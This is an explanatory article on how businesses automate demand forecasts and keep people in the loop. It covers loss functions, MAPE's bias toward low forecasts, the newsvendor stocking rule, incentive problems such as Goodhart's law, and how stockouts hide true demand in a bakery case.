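# Human oversight of automated business forecasts: setting objectives, overriding models and keeping the final decision

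## What is automated in a business forecast, and what is left to people?

A business forecast is an estimate of a future quantity that a company needs before it can act, such as next week's sales of a product, next quarter's costs or the price of a raw material. Companies have produced forecasts with statistical software for decades, and many now use machine learning, in which a program works out from past data how to predict later outcomes. Often the same software also turns the forecast into an order to a supplier or a price on a shelf. People still set the software's objective and change numbers they think are wrong, and someone usually has the right to approve or refuse the result. Most research on these controls concerns demand forecasting, the prediction of how much customers will buy, in retail and its supply chains. Its findings may not carry over to finance or strategy, where a company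 makes far fewer forecasts and waits longer to learn whether they were right.

### Forecast, objective and decision

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, such as "The shop will sell 412 bottles next week." Whether it turns out to be right does not depend on what the company wants. An objective is what the company wants, such as high profit, few empty shelves or little waste. A decision is what the company does, such as how much it orders, charges or spends. The decision depends on both the forecast and the objective. Two shops that each expect to sell 100 units should not order the same quantity if one sells fresh milk and the other sells batteries, because unsold milk spoils.

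In practice, people confuse objectives with forecasts. For example, a sales manager may enter 500 as the forecast because 500 is the target. *Forecasting Practices in US Corporations*, a 1994 survey, found that most practitioners preferred a bias in the forecast that was related to how their organisation rewarded people.

A good forecast can also lead to a bad decision. *Supply Chain Planning 2026* (2026), by Garro, Caffrey and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, describes a medical technology company whose planning software had settings for delivery times, capacity and existing stock that did not match its real operations. Even with accurate demand figures, the software planned too much production, and planners had to correct it by hand. Overriding the forecast would have been the wrong fix for those settings, because the fault lay in how the software turned the forecast into a production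 plan. Better settings, checks on the forecast and a stronger planning process cut the demand signal by about $100 million within months. This is a consultancy's account of an unnamed client, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

Some systems are designed to separate the forecast from the decision based on it. In a field experiment at a US chain of car-parts shops, people could change the demand forecast, which an algorithm then used to work out how much stock to hold. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editorial in the journal *Management Science*, concludes from that experiment that such a system should not be judged on forecast accuracy alone, because profit matters more.

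### One product through one week

A hypothetical retailer illustrates the role of people in forecasting. It sells a bottled iced tea, which it counts as one distinct product, or stock-keeping unit (SKU).

On Monday the system collects last week's sales. It had forecast 400 bottles, and the shops sold 440. It uses exponential smoothing, which moves the old forecast part of the way towards the latest result. With a smoothing factor of 0.3, the new forecast is 0.3 × 440 + 0.7 × 400 = 412 bottles a week. This is the baseline forecast, the number the system produces before anyone changes it.

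On Tuesday a demand planner, whose job is to review and adjust demand forecasts, looks at the forecast of 412. She knows the town will hold a street festival next week, and the system has no data on festivals, so she raises the forecast to 480. Her change is an override, and researchers also call it a judgmental adjustment because she has changed only the forecast.

On Wednesday the company holds its sales and operations planning meeting, where sales, supply and finance staff agree on one plan. (Many companies hold this meeting monthly and discuss whole product families, so a single iced tea would rarely get much attention.) Finance wants a higher number because the quarter is behind budget. The supply manager confirms that the bottler can deliver. The group keeps the figure at 480.

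On Thursday the system calculates the order. Its objective, which the managers set months ago, is to keep enough tea in stock to meet all demand in 95 weeks out of 100. Past forecast errors for this tea have a standard deviation of 55 bottles. If the errors follow a bell curve, meeting the objective requires a reserve of 1.645 × 55, or about 90 bottles. The shops will have 150 bottles left over at the weekend. The order is therefore 480 + 90 − 150 = 420 bottles, which the system rounds up to 18 cases of 24.

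On Friday a buyer approves the order for 18 cases. His formal right to approve, change or refuse the order is final decision authority. If he had cut the order to 12 cases because the storeroom was full, he would have changed the decision but left the forecast at 480.

So people act on the order at three points, and each of them can move it:

| What people do | Order |
|---|---|
| Accept the planner's 480, with the target at 95 weeks in 100 | 18 cases |
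| Set the target at 99 weeks in 100 instead | 20 cases |
| Leave the baseline of 412 unchanged | 15 cases |
| Refuse approval | 0 cases |

An auditor who sees only the final order cannot tell which of these people was responsible for it. The 95-in-100 target also has a wider reach than the planner's override, since it may apply to thousands of products for a year before anyone reviews it, while the override affects one product for one week. A company that carefully records overrides but not changes to targets therefore has no record of the decisions that can affect far more products.

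The business school IMD reports in *Demand for AI in demand planning* that planners at almost all the large multinationals it spoke to prefer to build their plans in Excel and then upload them to the expensive system meant to produce them. Garro and colleagues also found that many planners went back to spreadsheets after their company bought planning software. Such firms may have no real baseline forecast from the software, in which case nobody can tell whether the planner improved on it.

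### What produces the baseline

The smoothing rule from the iced tea example is decades old and still competitive. *Automated Demand Forecasting in small to medium-sized enterprises* (2024) describes an automated forecasting pipeline that five companies tried. A version of exponential smoothing that also tracks trend and season did better than the other models in the pipeline, and the pipeline as a whole beat naive forecasts at four of the five companies. Spare parts may sell nothing for weeks, so they need other methods. The standard one, Croston's method, estimates separately how often a sale occurs and how large it is. Gradient-boosted trees, a common type of machine-learning model, add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. Companies usually train them on many products at once. Nahrendorf, Minner and colleagues (2025), in *Automobile demand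 forecasting*, used them to predict monthly car sales for a German premium manufacturer and found that data on customers' online behaviour considerably improved the more detailed forecasts.

The newest type is the pretrained time-series model, such as Chronos or TimesFM. Its developers train it on many other data series, and a company can then use it without training it on the company's own sales. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares 24 methods, six of them pretrained models, on data from a working marketplace. The marketplace itself uses a much simpler method, which takes the figure for the same month of last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. No type of model performs best everywhere. *Integrating AI and Ensemble Forecasting* (2025), a study at a large manufacturer, interprets two decades of evidence as favouring ensembles, which combine the forecasts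 of several models.

Because of this variety, any finding about overrides depends partly on the baseline forecast being overridden. A planner who beats last year's number adjusted for momentum has not shown that she would beat a well-tuned ensemble. Companies also change the baseline while people continue to adjust it. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research at a multinational retailer that did this when it replaced a traditional model with an AI system.

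### Automation, adjustable automation and augmentation

Researchers distinguish three ways of dividing forecasting work between people and the system. In automation, the system produces the forecast and no person changes it. In adjustable automation, the system still produces it, but a person may change it at certain points. In augmentation, a person works on the forecast throughout, with the system's help.

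The clearest working version comes from Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*. They ran a field experiment at a multinational maker of consumer goods that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. The supplier's system forecast the retailer's demand for 1,888 SKUs in six steps:

1. It converted the retailer's product codes and checked for missing or mismatched data.
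2. It calculated what share of demand came from this retailer, and from each region.
3. It used those shares to produce a forecast for each product.
4. It combined the supplier's own forecast with the retailer's, giving each a weight.
5. It put the result into the form of a 13-week forecast.
6. It released the forecast, after any review, to the people who schedule production and distribution.

The researchers randomly assigned each SKU to one of the three arrangements for 50 weeks. For 873 SKUs, nobody intervened at any step. For 746 SKUs, forecasters could intervene only when the system calculated the demand shares and when it weighed the two forecasts against each other, the steps where knowledge of a promotion or a supply problem is most useful. For the remaining 269 SKUs, forecasters worked with the system at all six steps. The researchers kept this group small to limit the workload of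 the 15 forecasters. The arrangement with the smallest errors varied with how new the product was and with the forecast horizon.

People set up even the automated products. Revilla and colleagues define automation as limiting human involvement to the design stage, when people configure and train the algorithm, and they count setting the system's goals among the jobs that need a human expert. Automating the forecast therefore removes the planner's override but leaves the choice of objective with people. It also doesn't determine who approves the decision, since the six steps end when the forecast goes out to the schedulers. A company can automate every forecast and still require a person to approve every order, or it can let planners adjust forecasts freely and send the orders out without review.

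Other authors use the words more loosely. The *Management Science* editorial applies "augmentation" to nearly any task in which an algorithm supports a person instead of replacing one, which would also include adjustable automation. Companies also mix the arrangements. Garro and colleagues describe a consumer products firm whose software adjusts forecasts within preset limits for things like weather and competitors' prices, while planners handle the exceptions.

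### How many firms automate, and how many keep a person in the loop

No good single figure exists for either question. Official surveys give the most reliable numbers, but they cover AI in general. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology. Only 12% used machine learning to process data, the category closest to forecasting. The ONS also notes that results depend heavily on the survey method. Surveys of senior executives have found that 78% of firms in the US and 71% in the UK use AI.

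The departments that depend on demand forecasts seem to use AI less than others. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census survey to examine which business functions use AI. Distribution, production and sourcing came last, and retail and wholesale firms lagged behind other sectors. Only about one business in ten responded, though that was still some 117,000 businesses. These figures probably understate how much forecasting is automated, because a retailer whose software has been smoothing sales figures for twenty years may well answer that it does not use AI.

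The figures on forecasting itself come from firms that sell research or advice. Planning Survey 26, from the planning-software analyst firm BARC, reports that the share of companies using AI for predictive planning and forecasting rose from 11% to 27% within twelve months. Of its 804 responses, 578 came from users of specialised planning software, so it probably overstates the share among companies at large. Garro and colleagues surveyed more than 180 planning leaders in late 2025. More than 70% of their companies had invested in advanced planning systems, and demand forecasting was the AI application they had most often taken beyond a pilot. Forecasting with no regular human involvement, which the research firm Gartner (2025) calls "touchless", is rarer. Gartner describes its adoption as limited and gives no current percentage. Gartner's much-repeated prediction of 70% of large organisations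 by 2030 is for AI-based forecasting of any kind, including forecasting that people regularly take part in.

There is even less data on human review. The closest official figure comes from Bonney and colleagues, who report that 66% of the firms that use AI use it only to assist with tasks, not to take them over. But that figure covers every kind of task, so a firm whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one whose planners check a forecast. Garro and colleagues write that even the most advanced companies keep people responsible for complex trade-offs and high-impact decisions, but they don't say how many companies that is. Research papers treat review by a planner as routine. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) describes it that way before proposing to give the planner's work to a language model. None of these surveys counts the firms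 in which a planner can still change the forecast, or those in which a manager must approve the resulting order.

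## How does a business goal become something a system can optimise?

"Keep customers happy without wasting money" is a sensible goal for a company, but a program cannot calculate with it until somebody turns it into quantities. How they do that changes what the company orders.

### From the goal to the loss function

The retailer with the iced tea wants to earn money on the tea without leaving customers in front of an empty shelf. To judge whether it is succeeding, it picks key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measured quantities such as the share of weeks in which no shop ran out. (A KPI can be a poor stand-in for the goal, and then the later steps carry the mistake into every order.)

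The ordering software maximises or minimises one quantity, called its objective function. For the tea, that could be the average cost of holding stock. Minimising this cost alone would mean holding no stock, so the managers add a constraint, a condition that every acceptable plan must meet. Theirs is the 95-in-100 target for meeting all demand. Other constraints are physical, such as case size and the number of bottles the bottler can fill in a week.

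The forecasting model has a separate objective. During training, the software tries different settings for the model and keeps those that give the smallest errors on past sales. The loss function sets how heavily each error counts. A common one is mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared errors, which counts one error of 20 as much as four errors of 10.

The people who make these choices usually sit in different departments, and some of the choices get made by nobody in particular:

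| Step | For the iced tea | Who usually decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Profit without empty shelves | Senior management | Each department follows its own |
| KPI | Share of weeks with no shortage | Heads of sales, supply and finance | The figures already on the dashboard |
| Objective function | Lowest cost of holding stock | Supply chain managers and analysts | The software vendor's preset |
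| Constraints | 95 weeks in 100, whole cases, bottler's capacity | Supply planners | Last year's settings |
| Loss function | Squared error | Data scientist or vendor | The software's default, usually squared error |

A single objective function can contain many judgements. Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, replayed retail sales data through a simulated planning system and scored each plan by the sum of five costs. Each unit in stock cost 1 per period, and each unit of unmet demand cost 5. Changing the order from one period to the next cost 0.05 per unit, each unit requested above capacity cost 0.10, and each switch to a different forecasting model cost 0.05. Capacity was also a constraint, since it capped every order.

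The researchers chose these weights themselves and state that the weights do not represent any company's real costs. They are fine for comparing methods, but a company that copied them would be adopting someone else's judgment that an unmet order is five times as bad as a unit left in stock. Some rules in such a system also make little difference. One control that Xu and colleagues tested changed only 15 of 681 executed plans.

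### What the loss function makes the forecast mean

Demand next week could take many values, and a forecast reduces them to one number. Which number is best depends on the loss function. Suppose a product sold 60, 90, 100, 130 and 170 units in five comparable weeks, and next week is equally likely to resemble any of them. Four loss functions lead to four different forecasts:

| Loss function | Best forecast | What the number is |
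|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 110 | The mean |
| Absolute error | 100 | The median, with as many outcomes above it as below |
| Quantile loss set at 75% | 130 | The 75th percentile |
| Percentage error | 90 | A value below the median |

Minimising absolute error leads to the median. Raising the forecast by one unit brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below it, so the total error keeps falling until the two groups are equal in number. Under squared error, an outcome's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the forecast, so the best forecast is the mean, where the distances to outcomes above and below add up to the same total. Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, penalises forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. At the 75% setting, the penalty for forecasting one unit too low is three times the penalty for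 forecasting one unit too high, so the best forecast has about three-quarters of the outcomes below it.

The choice of measure can put an ignorant forecaster ahead of an expert. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated a volatile asset price and scored three forecasters on 100,000 forecasts each. One knew how the simulation produced the prices and always forecast the true mean. The other two ignored the data, one always forecasting 5 and the other 0.05. The expert had the lowest squared error, but the forecaster who always answered 0.05 had the lowest absolute and percentage errors. Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or say which quantity they want, such as the mean or a particular percentile; otherwise, the rankings mean very little.

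Businesses usually measure forecast error with the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides the size of each error by actual demand and averages the results. Gneiting collects four surveys of companies and other organisations. Only 9% of respondents used percentage error in the 1982 survey, but 44% to 52% did in the three published between 1995 and 2007. Use of squared error, the usual default for training, had fallen to 10% or less in those later surveys. So a company can easily train its model on one measure and judge the result on another.

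MAPE favours low forecasts, which is a serious flaw when the forecasts are used for ordering. Suppose demand will be either 50 or 150, with equal chance. If the forecast is 50, the error is zero half the time and 67% (100 out of 150) the other half, which averages 33%. If the forecast is 100, the true mean, the error is 100% (50 out of 50) half the time and 33% (50 out of 150) the other half, which averages 67%, twice the error of the lower forecast.

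| Forecast | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Expected MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 50 | 67% |
| 150 | 5,000 | 50 | 100% |

For any forecast between 50 and 150, the expected MAPE is the forecast divided by 150, so every unit added to the forecast makes the score worse. This happens because MAPE divides each error by actual demand, so a miss of 50 units counts three times as much when demand is 50 as when it is 150.

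*Error measures*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, shows the same effect with an ordinary die. Always forecasting 3.5, the average roll, gives an expected MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. A forecaster who understands this could improve the score by cutting every number the system produces by 10%. Even when nobody is gaming the measure, a company that uses MAPE to choose between forecasting methods systematically picks ones that forecast too low, according to *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, which adds that practitioners generally do not know this. The bias also affects how to read research on overrides, because scoring planners on MAPE penalises those who raise forecasts more than those who lower them.

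Switching to absolute error does not always help. A spare part that sells an average of 0.6 units a week may well sell nothing in more than half of all weeks, which would make its median demand zero. *Error measures* points out that the forecast with the smallest absolute error for such a part is zero every week. A company that followed this forecast would never stock the part. Minimising squared error still gives the mean of 0.6, but a few extreme weeks can dominate the squared error.

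### How much to stock when demand is uncertain

The newsvendor problem is the standard way to turn an uncertain forecast into an order. It is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning and cannot sell the leftovers the next day.

Suppose every unit of unmet demand costs the company 6, in lost profit and annoyed customers, and every unsold unit costs 2. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Now consider adding one more unit to the stock. If demand exceeds the stock, the extra unit saves 6. If it does not, the extra unit wastes 2. Adding units is worthwhile as long as

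6 × (chance that demand exceeds the stock) > 2 × (chance that it does not).

The two sides are equal when the chance that the stock covers demand is 6 ÷ (6 + 2) = 0.75. The right stock level is therefore the 75th percentile of demand, which on this bell curve is 500 + 0.674 × 100, or about 567 units. Stocking 567 units costs about 254 per period on average, 20% less than the cost of about 319 from stocking the mean of 500.

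Quantile loss at the 75% setting weights errors in the same three-to-one ratio as these costs. A company could therefore train a model with this loss to predict the stock level without forecasting the mean first.

Past sales can supply the mean of 500 and the standard deviation of 100, but they do not contain the 6. That is a business judgement, and the answer moves with it:

| Cost of one unit short | Cost of one unit left over | Percentile to stock | Units |
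|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50th | 500 |
| 6 | 2 | 75th | 567 |
| 12 | 2 | 86th | 607 |
| 18 | 2 | 90th | 628 |

The cost of a surplus is fairly easy to measure, since it consists of things like storage, insurance and lost value. *Choice under uncertainty*, another chapter of the textbook, explains that the cost of a shortage is harder to measure because it depends on whether the customer buys a substitute, waits, or goes to a competitor and stays there. The chapter cites research at a mail-order business where the indirect cost of a shortage, from other items not bought and customers returning less often, was almost twice the revenue lost on the missing item. Managers who find this too hard to estimate sometimes just demand a very high service level (the chance of meeting all demand), such as 99.99%, and then pay for far too much stock.

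The formula also works backwards, so it can check targets that nobody derived from costs. A service level of 95% is right only if a missing unit costs 19 times as much as a surplus one, because 19 ÷ 20 = 0.95. At 99% the ratio is 99 to 1. The iced tea managers should therefore move from 95 weeks in 100 to 99 only if they think an empty shelf costs about five times as much as they had assumed. A ratio of 99 to 1 could be reasonable for tea but would be very hard to defend for fresh milk. Real ordering systems must also handle delivery delays, minimum orders and discounts, so the newsvendor formula gives the principle but seldom the final quantity.

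The right service level varies by product because the costs do. *Empirical newsvendor biases*, a study of one manufacturer's ordering, found that the company set service levels for groups of products rather than individual ones. It met its targets, but at a higher cost than necessary. A group can average 95% with 99% on a thin-margin product and 91% on a very profitable one, even though the more profitable product should have the higher level.

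### When planners put the safety margin into the forecast

If a company never says whether its forecasts should represent expected demand or a safe stock level, planners will decide for themselves. In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) studied four companies based in Britain, including a nationwide retailer whose four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week. The forecasters changed only about 8% of these, but their upward changes looked very poor. These changes raised the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction.

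Part of the explanation was that the forecasters were often trying to estimate a level that demand would rarely exceed, rather than expected demand, so that the shops would not run out. They called the result a forecast. If the system's figure was 500 units, a forecaster might enter 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. Fildes and Goodwin accept that MAPE was an unfair test of these figures.

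Scoring a stocking decision as a forecast can be unfair, as the newsvendor example shows. Stocking 567 units instead of 500 cuts the average cost by 20%, but scored as a forecast of demand, 567 has an average error of 97 units, against 80 for 500. The figure of 83% may also be unfair to forecasters. An upward change that is too large or in the wrong direction leaves the final number above actual demand, and a forecaster who wanted enough stock to meet demand five times out of six would end up above it about 83% of the time.

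Even so, the retailer had never decided what chance of running out was acceptable or checked whether the changes left it with too much stock or too little, so nobody could say whether 550 was the right margin or a wild guess. Other managers could also mistake the number for expected demand and base their own plans on it, perhaps adding a second safety margin. The forecasters also added the safety margin and allowed for promotions in a single step. Fildes and Goodwin recommend that planners first estimate the most likely demand and only then adjust for the costs of having too much or too little.

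The confusion extends beyond one retailer. In *A hidden anchor*, Fahimnia, Arvan and colleagues used a laboratory experiment, informed by data from two large makers of consumer goods, to test whether forecasters distinguish a demand forecast from a demand plan. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2025) summarises the evidence so far that forecasters often build service levels into their forecasts even when explicitly told not to. A clear instruction is therefore probably not enough to prevent this. A system with separate fields for expected demand and the safety margin would at least record both.

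### Several goals at once

Most companies have KPIs that conflict. More stock means fewer empty shelves but more waste, and steadier orders suit the factory but respond more slowly to customer demand. Optimisation software can handle such conflicts in three main ways.

A weighted sum multiplies each KPI by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results, as Xu and colleagues do with their five costs. The weights are hard to choose. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a school principal who wants a new timetable for ten schools. The principal wants to minimise both the largest number of students who start at the same time and the average change from current start times, with twice as much weight on the number of students. But the first quantity is measured in students and the second in minutes. If the software added them without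 rescaling, moving one student out of the busiest slot would justify adding two minutes to the average change. Somebody has to put both quantities on a common scale before "twice the weight" is meaningful.

A constraint avoids the exchange rate by setting a limit on one KPI and optimising another. The principal also demands that one particular school not start at 7:50, and no saving elsewhere can make up for breaking that rule. Constraints suit legal requirements and physical limits, but they suit preferences less well because a plan that narrowly misses the limit is ruled out entirely. With a minimum service level of 95%, the software will reject a plan that reaches 94.9%, however much money it would save, and will give no extra credit to a plan that reaches 97%.

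Both methods require managers to know what they want before they see any results. In the remaining method, the software produces many plans that are all close to the best on the main KPI, and people choose among them for reasons nobody had written down.

San Francisco's school district had to turn its goals into something an algorithm could optimise when it changed its start times. California had barred high schools from starting before 8:30, and the district's schools had as many as 18 different start times. Start times affect the cost of school buses, because a bus can serve several schools only if they start at different times. Lian's *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the officials understood the aims but could not solve the scheduling problem, while the researchers had the algorithms but did not know enough about the aims.

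An earlier attempt in Boston had failed. According to UVA Darden, the business school where the project's co-author Arthur Delarue works, Boston's school committee unanimously approved an optimised timetable, but the district shelved it two weeks later after parents and city councillors protested. For San Francisco, the researchers gave up on finding the single best timetable. They used a rougher estimate of bus costs, which cut the time needed to produce a timetable from 30 minutes in Boston to tens of seconds. They then narrowed the possibilities to a few thousand good ones and built a spreadsheet in which officials could tick constraints and see the best timetables that remained.

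Using the tool helped the officials work out their priorities. The researchers say that the district had many competing objectives that were "not even well-defined, let alone prioritized". The timetable they chose has three start times, 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many neighbouring elementary schools also finish at the same time so that teachers can train together, a benefit that no calculation of bus costs includes. The published version of *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision* (2025) reports that the district changed start times at all 133 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year on transport. A survey of nearly 28,000 elementary school families and staff found majority support, according to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025).

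It is hard to say how much the tool contributed to this success. Unlike Boston, San Francisco had a legal deadline and was teaching online during the pandemic, so families were going to have new routines anyway. A school timetable is also a single large decision that officials can spend months on, whereas a retailer makes thousands of small ones a week. The closest equivalent in business is the occasional choice of service levels and cost weights, where managers could look at a range of plans before fixing the settings.

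Drossman and colleagues used a smaller version of the San Francisco problem to test the value of going back and forth. Language models played the stakeholders, each with hidden preferences written by the researchers, and talked to another language model that could run the optimisation. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, stakeholders got the best possible timetable 65% of the time. With a single exchange the figure was 17%, even when the stakeholder tried to explain everything at the start. Because the simulated stakeholders had fixed preferences, the result shows how hard it is to communicate an objective in one go, but not whether real managers change their minds about what they want when they see the options.

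### Training a model on the cost of the decision

Normally a company trains its forecasting model to make small errors, then feeds the forecast into the ordering software. *Decision-focused learning* joins the two steps. During training, the model makes a forecast, the ordering software turns it into a decision, and the training program compares the cost of that decision with the cost of the best decision the company could have made if it had known true demand. The difference is called regret, and training adjusts the model to make the average regret small. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), a tutorial on the method, attributes its appeal to the mismatch between forecast error and the quality of decisions. In the iced tea example, forecasts of 470 and 490 both lead to an order of 18 cases, but two forecasts only two bottles apart can lead to orders that differ by a whole case.

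That example also shows why such training is difficult. Training programs make small changes to a model in the direction that lowers the loss. Here most small changes leave the order as it was, and a few make it jump, so there is usually no direction to follow, as *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains. Researchers get round this by training on a smoother substitute for regret. Many methods also have to solve the ordering problem repeatedly during training, which severely limits the size of problem they can handle, according to *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates* (2025). The gain over ordinary training also varies. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) notes that when costs are linear, reducing squared error can also reduce expected regret.

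A company that adopts this method needs to get its costs right before training, because training builds them into the model. If the cost of a shortage later changes from 6 to 12, the company has to retrain the model, whereas a company with a separate forecast only has to change a setting in its ordering software. The model's output may also no longer estimate expected demand, so a finance department that used it to predict revenue would repeat the British retailer's mistake.

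## What goes wrong when the indicator is a poor stand-in for the goal?

Software that optimises a KPI will usually improve it, but whether the company benefits depends on how closely the KPI follows the goal behind it. Economists and management scholars studied this problem long before companies had machine-learning forecasts, mostly by looking at how people respond to pay and targets.

### Bad rewards, worn-out measures and displaced effort

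In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, Kerr (1995) argues that people find out what an organisation rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. For example, a university hopes for good teaching but rewards research, so its professors neglect their teaching. Whoever chose the reward is responsible for this problem, which was present from the start.

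Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that such rewards are often wiser than they look, because organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals. A retailer might reward its buyers for low waste and rely on shop managers to complain about empty shelves. If software takes over the buyers' target and nobody passes on the complaints, nothing offsets the pressure to cut waste.

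In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Suppose the bakery branches with the least unsold bread have always been those whose managers know their customers, so low waste is a fair sign of good ordering. If head office starts to reward low waste, any branch can achieve it by ordering too little, and head office can no longer use the figure to identify good managers.

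*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows that rewarding a measure can do harm even when the measure is accurate and nobody can cheat on it. In the paper's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and rewarding one draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a demand planner is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage and does not mind how she divides them between forecasting and finding out from shops what customers wanted but could not get. The company can measure how accurate her forecasts are, but not how well she does the second task. If the value of her work is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other, an even split gives 20 × 20 = 400. A bonus for accuracy moves all her hours to forecasting, so even if she now works 45 hours, the value is 45 × 0 = 0. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in such cases,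 where the work is worthless without the unmeasured task.

In less extreme cases some bonus is worthwhile. If the company can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, their formula for the best bonus reduces to

bonus = B₁ − k × B₂.

Here B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and k is how much effort on the unmeasured task is displaced by each extra unit of effort on the measured one. With B₁ = 10, B₂ = 8 and k = 0.5, the best bonus is 6. If B₂ is 20 instead, it is zero. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the best bonus is above 10.

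Each problem calls for a different remedy. Kerr's university should reward something else. A company with Goodhart's problem has to keep checking whether its measure still follows the goal. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weaker incentives, or giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. This last kind of remedy matters more for ordering software than for people, because a program ignores any quantity missing from its objective, while a planner on a fixed wage may still ring the shops because she wants to do the job well.

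### A bakery that forecast less and sold less

Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, studied a bakery company that introduced an AI system to forecast sales and let staff override its forecasts. They used records of more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months. Staff quickly came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. Overrides made the errors larger. Judged on accuracy, the project was a success, but the forecasts drifted downwards over time, and sales fell too.

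Forecasts and sales both fell in the records, and Fahse and Schmitt attribute the fall in sales to the lower forecasts. They explain that the system was meant to reduce forecast error and therefore overproduction, so the bakery baked less and had less to sell. This is plausible, but sales can also fall because a competitor opens nearby or customers change their habits, and any good system would then forecast less as well. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know whether shelves emptied earlier in the day as the years went on, and whether sales held up better in branches that kept baking more.

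### How low stock hides demand

A company that learns about demand from its own sales can push its forecasts down without any change in what customers want. Suppose daily demand for a loaf is 80, 100 or 120, with equal chance, and the bakery makes 100. It sells 80 on a slow day and 100 on each of the others, because on the busiest days it runs out. Average sales are 93.3. The software treats this as average demand and sets the next period's stock to 93.3. Sales are now 80, 93.3 or 93.3, which average 88.9, and so on:

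| Period | Stock | Average sales | Average unsold | Average unmet demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 4.4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 3.0 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 85.9 | 84.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| In the long run | 80.0 | 80.0 | 0 | 20.0 |

As long as stock is between 80 and 100, the new stock is (80 + 2 × old stock) ÷ 3, so stock moves a third of the way to 80 each period. Starting with 120 loaves only delays the decline by one period, since average sales are then 100. True average demand is 100 throughout.

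A manager who watches waste sees steady improvement. Measured forecast error also falls if the company compares its forecasts with sales. When the forecast is also the stock level, sales can never exceed it, so a forecast that is too low is recorded as correct. With 100 loaves, the recorded error averages 6.7, while the true error, measured against demand, averages 13.3. With 80 loaves, the recorded error is zero, but the true error is 20 and a fifth of demand goes unmet.

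The same flaw may affect the finding about overrides. Suppose a baker raises the forecast from 80 to 100 and sells all 20 extra loaves on two days out of three. Her change still increases the average recorded error from zero to 6.7 loaves. If Fahse and Schmitt calculated errors from recorded sales, some overrides they count as harmful could have earned the bakery money.

Bakers can also override a forecast for reasons that an error measure leaves out. *When We Know More than AI Can Tell* (Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold, 2025) draws on interviews and almost a million forecasting decisions at a bakery chain in Central Europe. It found that craft workers overruled the system deliberately. They used what they could see and sense on the spot, which the system had no data on, and they sometimes put the demands of their craft above economic efficiency. Whether the company should accept lower efficiency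 for the sake of craft depends on its goals and can't be settled by measuring forecast error.

### Breaking the loop

A safety margin stops the decline only if it is large enough. If the bakery always stocks 20 loaves more than average sales, stock settles at 120 and sales match demand. If it adds only 5, stock settles at 95. The manager believes the bakery holds 5 loaves more than average demand, when it holds 5 fewer. Calculating the margin from past variation in sales does not solve this, because running out also hides variation in demand. Demand has a standard deviation of about 16 loaves, but when the bakery stocks 95, sales have a standard deviation of only about 7.

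A better fix is to record when each product runs out. Sales on a sold-out day are only a minimum for demand, and statistical methods for *censored data* (values known only to lie beyond some limit) can treat them that way. The time of the last sale also helps in estimating demand. If a shop is open for ten hours and sells its 100 loaves in the first eight hours and twenty minutes, it would have sold 120 with enough stock, assuming customers arrive evenly. Deleting the sold-out days makes the estimate worse, because in the example it leaves only the days when demand was 80.

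These methods need some days on which the shop did not run out. Once stock has fallen to 80, the shop sells exactly 80 loaves every day, and the sales totals contain no sign that demand was ever higher. To find out what demand is, the company then has to overstock on purpose, perhaps in a few branches for a few weeks. Stocking 120 loaves leaves an average of 20 unsold per day.

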